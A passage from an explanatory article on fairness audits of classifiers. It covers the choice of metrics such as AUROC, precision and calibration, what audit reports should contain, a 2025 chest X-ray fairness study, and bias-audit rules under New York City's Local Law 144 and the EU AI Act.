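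The guidance is equally critical of partial AUROC and of fixed recall targets, which many medical audits use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers can imply very different cut-offs depending on the base rate, even though the requirement sounds reasonable. In the running example, finding 90% of positives in both groups means flagging people in A with a 19% chance of being positive and people in B with a chance below 2%.

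The 90% recall target that Jaspers and colleagues used in RARE25 is of this kind. The winning system raised about 28 false alarms for every image with neoplasia, which is acceptable only to a clinic that values finding one such image more than avoiding 28 false alarms. A fixed recall target is a reasonable basis for a competition because it is easy to state in advance and hard to manipulate. A clinic that adopts one should work out how many false alarms it implies per detection and decide whether to accept them.

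Plotting ROC or precision-recall curves is useful when an auditor compares groups, because the curves help show whether a gap between groups comes from the threshold or from the score itself. Van Calster and colleagues think that plotting them adds nothing useful to AUROC and net benefit, but they were writing about judging a model in one population. Their only specific suggestion about groups is to draw a calibration chart for each.

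Their advice on calibration matters for setting thresholds. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% cut-off. In practice, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, net benefit and the other sound measures improved or stayed the same. Accuracy and F1 got noticeably worse, so an auditor who relied on accuracy would have rejected the correction.

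### Matching the measure to the question

An auditor who knows what question to answer can usually tell which measure to report, and which common alternative would mislead.

| Audit question | Measure for each group | Measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score rank positives above negatives equally well? | ROC curve and AUROC, or average precision at one common base rate | AUPRC at each group's own base rate |
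| How many people does the classifier miss? | Recall at the threshold in use, and missed people per 1,000 | AUROC, which doesn't involve a threshold |
| How heavy is the burden on people who are flagged? | Precision at the group's real base rate, and false alarms per 1,000 | FPR, which is 5% in both A and B when 20% and 75% of flags are wrong |
| Who gets a scarce service? | The share of each group's positives who get a place when everyone competes for the same places | AUROC within each group |

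Suppose a clinic has 1,000 places for the 20,000 people in A and B. If it fills them by calibrated probability, about 958 places go to people who need one, but only about 27 of those people are from B. The clinic reaches 47% of A's positives and 14% of B's. If it fills the places by raw score, it reaches 42% of the positives in each group, including about 85 of B's 200, but the number of correctly filled places falls to about 934.

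With the raw score, the clinic fills 24 fewer places correctly and takes about 58 more people from B. Both rules give the same AUROC within each group and fill the same number of places, so an audit that reported only these figures would not show the choice between the rules.

### What a report should show

A reader should be able to check the auditor's conclusion and work out measures that the auditor left out. For each group, that takes:

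- the base rate, and whether it comes from a random sample or from existing records;
- the number of people, and the number of positives among them;
- the four counts of the confusion matrix at the threshold in use, with recall, FPR and precision;
- the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve, with the threshold in use marked on both;
- a calibration chart, if anyone will treat the scores as probabilities;
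- a confidence interval for each measure, and the smallest gap between groups that the audit could have detected.

The counts are the most important numbers to report. From 160 true positives, 490 false positives, 40 false negatives and 9,310 true negatives, a reader can calculate any confusion-matrix metric for group B at the threshold of 1.64, and can convert the classifier's precision to another base rate.

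The marked point matters because a curve shows performance at every threshold, but people in each group are affected by the results at only one. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox draws ROC, precision-recall-gain and calibration curves by group, with confidence intervals, and highlights each group's position at a given threshold. It needs a table of predictions, true outcomes and personal characteristics, but no access to the model, so an outside auditor can use it on data from a company that won't share its model.

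*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports that 40 of 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC when patients from different hospitals were combined, although none did within any single hospital. The racial mix of patients differed between hospitals, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races. Auditors should therefore report results for each site separately.

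Second, the right unit of analysis is the patient, not the image. The researchers randomly reassigned race among patients, so any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in FPR 52% of the time. A test that resampled whole patients found one 5% of the time, the expected rate. An audit with 8,000 images from 2,000 patients therefore has to report both counts and calculate its confidence intervals at the patient level.

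### A radiology study from 2025

Published fairness results often fall short of this list. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues made more than 565,000 artificial chest X-rays, balanced by sex and race as far as they could. They trained a classifier on these images and then on about 66,000 real ones, and compared it with a classifier trained only on the real ones.

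They measured the gap between groups in two ways. The first, which they call AUROC parity, is the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups. The second, the underdiagnosis gap, is the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which the classifier labels ill patients "no finding".

| Dataset and groups | Measure | Real images only | Artificial images first |
|---|---|---|---|
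| MIMIC, by sex and race | AUROC gap | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| | Underdiagnosis gap | 0.260 | 0.210 |
| CheXpert, by sex and race | AUROC gap | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| | Underdiagnosis gap | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| PadChest, by sex and age | AUROC gap | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| | Underdiagnosis gap | 0.603 | 0.490 |

The name "AUROC parity" could mislead a hurried reader, because the groups are far from parity. On MIMIC, an AUROC gap of 0.149 did not change while the underdiagnosis gap shrank by a fifth.

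Moroianu and colleagues treat the smaller underdiagnosis gap as an improvement in fairness, and it may be one. But the underdiagnosis rate is hard to compare with the AUROC, because it concerns only "no finding" while the AUROC is an average over eight labels. It also depends on a threshold, which they set separately for each classifier to maximize F1 on validation data. If the new classifier had a stricter threshold for "no finding", it would have called fewer people healthy in every group. That alone could narrow the gap, but it would also label more healthy people as ill.

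For groups defined by sex and age, the classifiers trained only on artificial images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps, although their AUROC on MIMIC was slightly lower than that of the classifier trained only on real images (0.756 against 0.772). The study's three fairness measures don't include recall for "no finding", which would show whether more healthy people were being labelled as ill. A ROC curve for "no finding" in each group, with the threshold marked, would also show this.

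### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, one of the most specific legal requirements for bias audits, prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

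The detailed requirements are in a city rule, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists as *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor must do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

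None of these figures requires knowing who would have done the job well, so nobody can draw a ROC or precision-recall curve from them. The selection rate is a mixture of recall and FPR:

selection rate = b · recall + (1 − b) · FPR

Even a reader who knows the base rate b can't work out the error rates from the selection rate alone, because that gives one equation with two unknowns. For example, a tool that picked 20% of group A at random would have the same selection rate for that group as the classifier does at a threshold of 1.64.

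The impact ratio can also be higher for a worse tool. Suppose A and B are groups of applicants and positives are those who would do the job well. At the threshold of 1.64, the classifier selects 20% of A and 6.5% of B, so B's impact ratio is 0.33. A perfect classifier would select 20% and 2%, for a ratio of 0.10, and random selection would have a ratio of 1. The rule's two methods also give different ratios for the same tool. If the employer reported scores instead of selections, 55% of A and 45% of B would score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82.

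The impact ratio is still useful. Employers rarely know how rejected applicants would have performed, and their ratings of the people they hired may be biased. The ratio avoids both problems because it doesn't require true outcomes. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate further, though it can't show whether the tool or the pool of applicants is the cause.

Employers must publish the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, the number of applicants in each group and an explanation of the data. The auditor may leave a group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but the summary must justify the exclusion and still give the group's numbers. Readers can use the number of applicants to judge how uncertain a rate is, although the rule doesn't require confidence intervals.

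In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. The Comptroller criticised how DCWP handled complaints and found mistakes in its checks of employers' compliance.

The European Union's AI Act covers more uses but gives less detail. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, note that it defines neither bias nor fairness. For high-risk systems, the Act requires both the technical documentation and the instructions for use to describe performance for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used. Barr and colleagues say developers therefore face a technical requirement with little guidance on how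 to meet it. They expect standards to supply the practical detail, but European standards bodies were still writing them.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a provider has to check which date applies to its system.

The annex on technical documentation requires degrees of accuracy by group. If a provider interpreted accuracy as the share of correct decisions, B would look better served than A at the threshold of 1.64, but only because B has more negatives. Reporting the four counts for each group would give the accuracy and show how many people the system misses and how many it wrongly flags.
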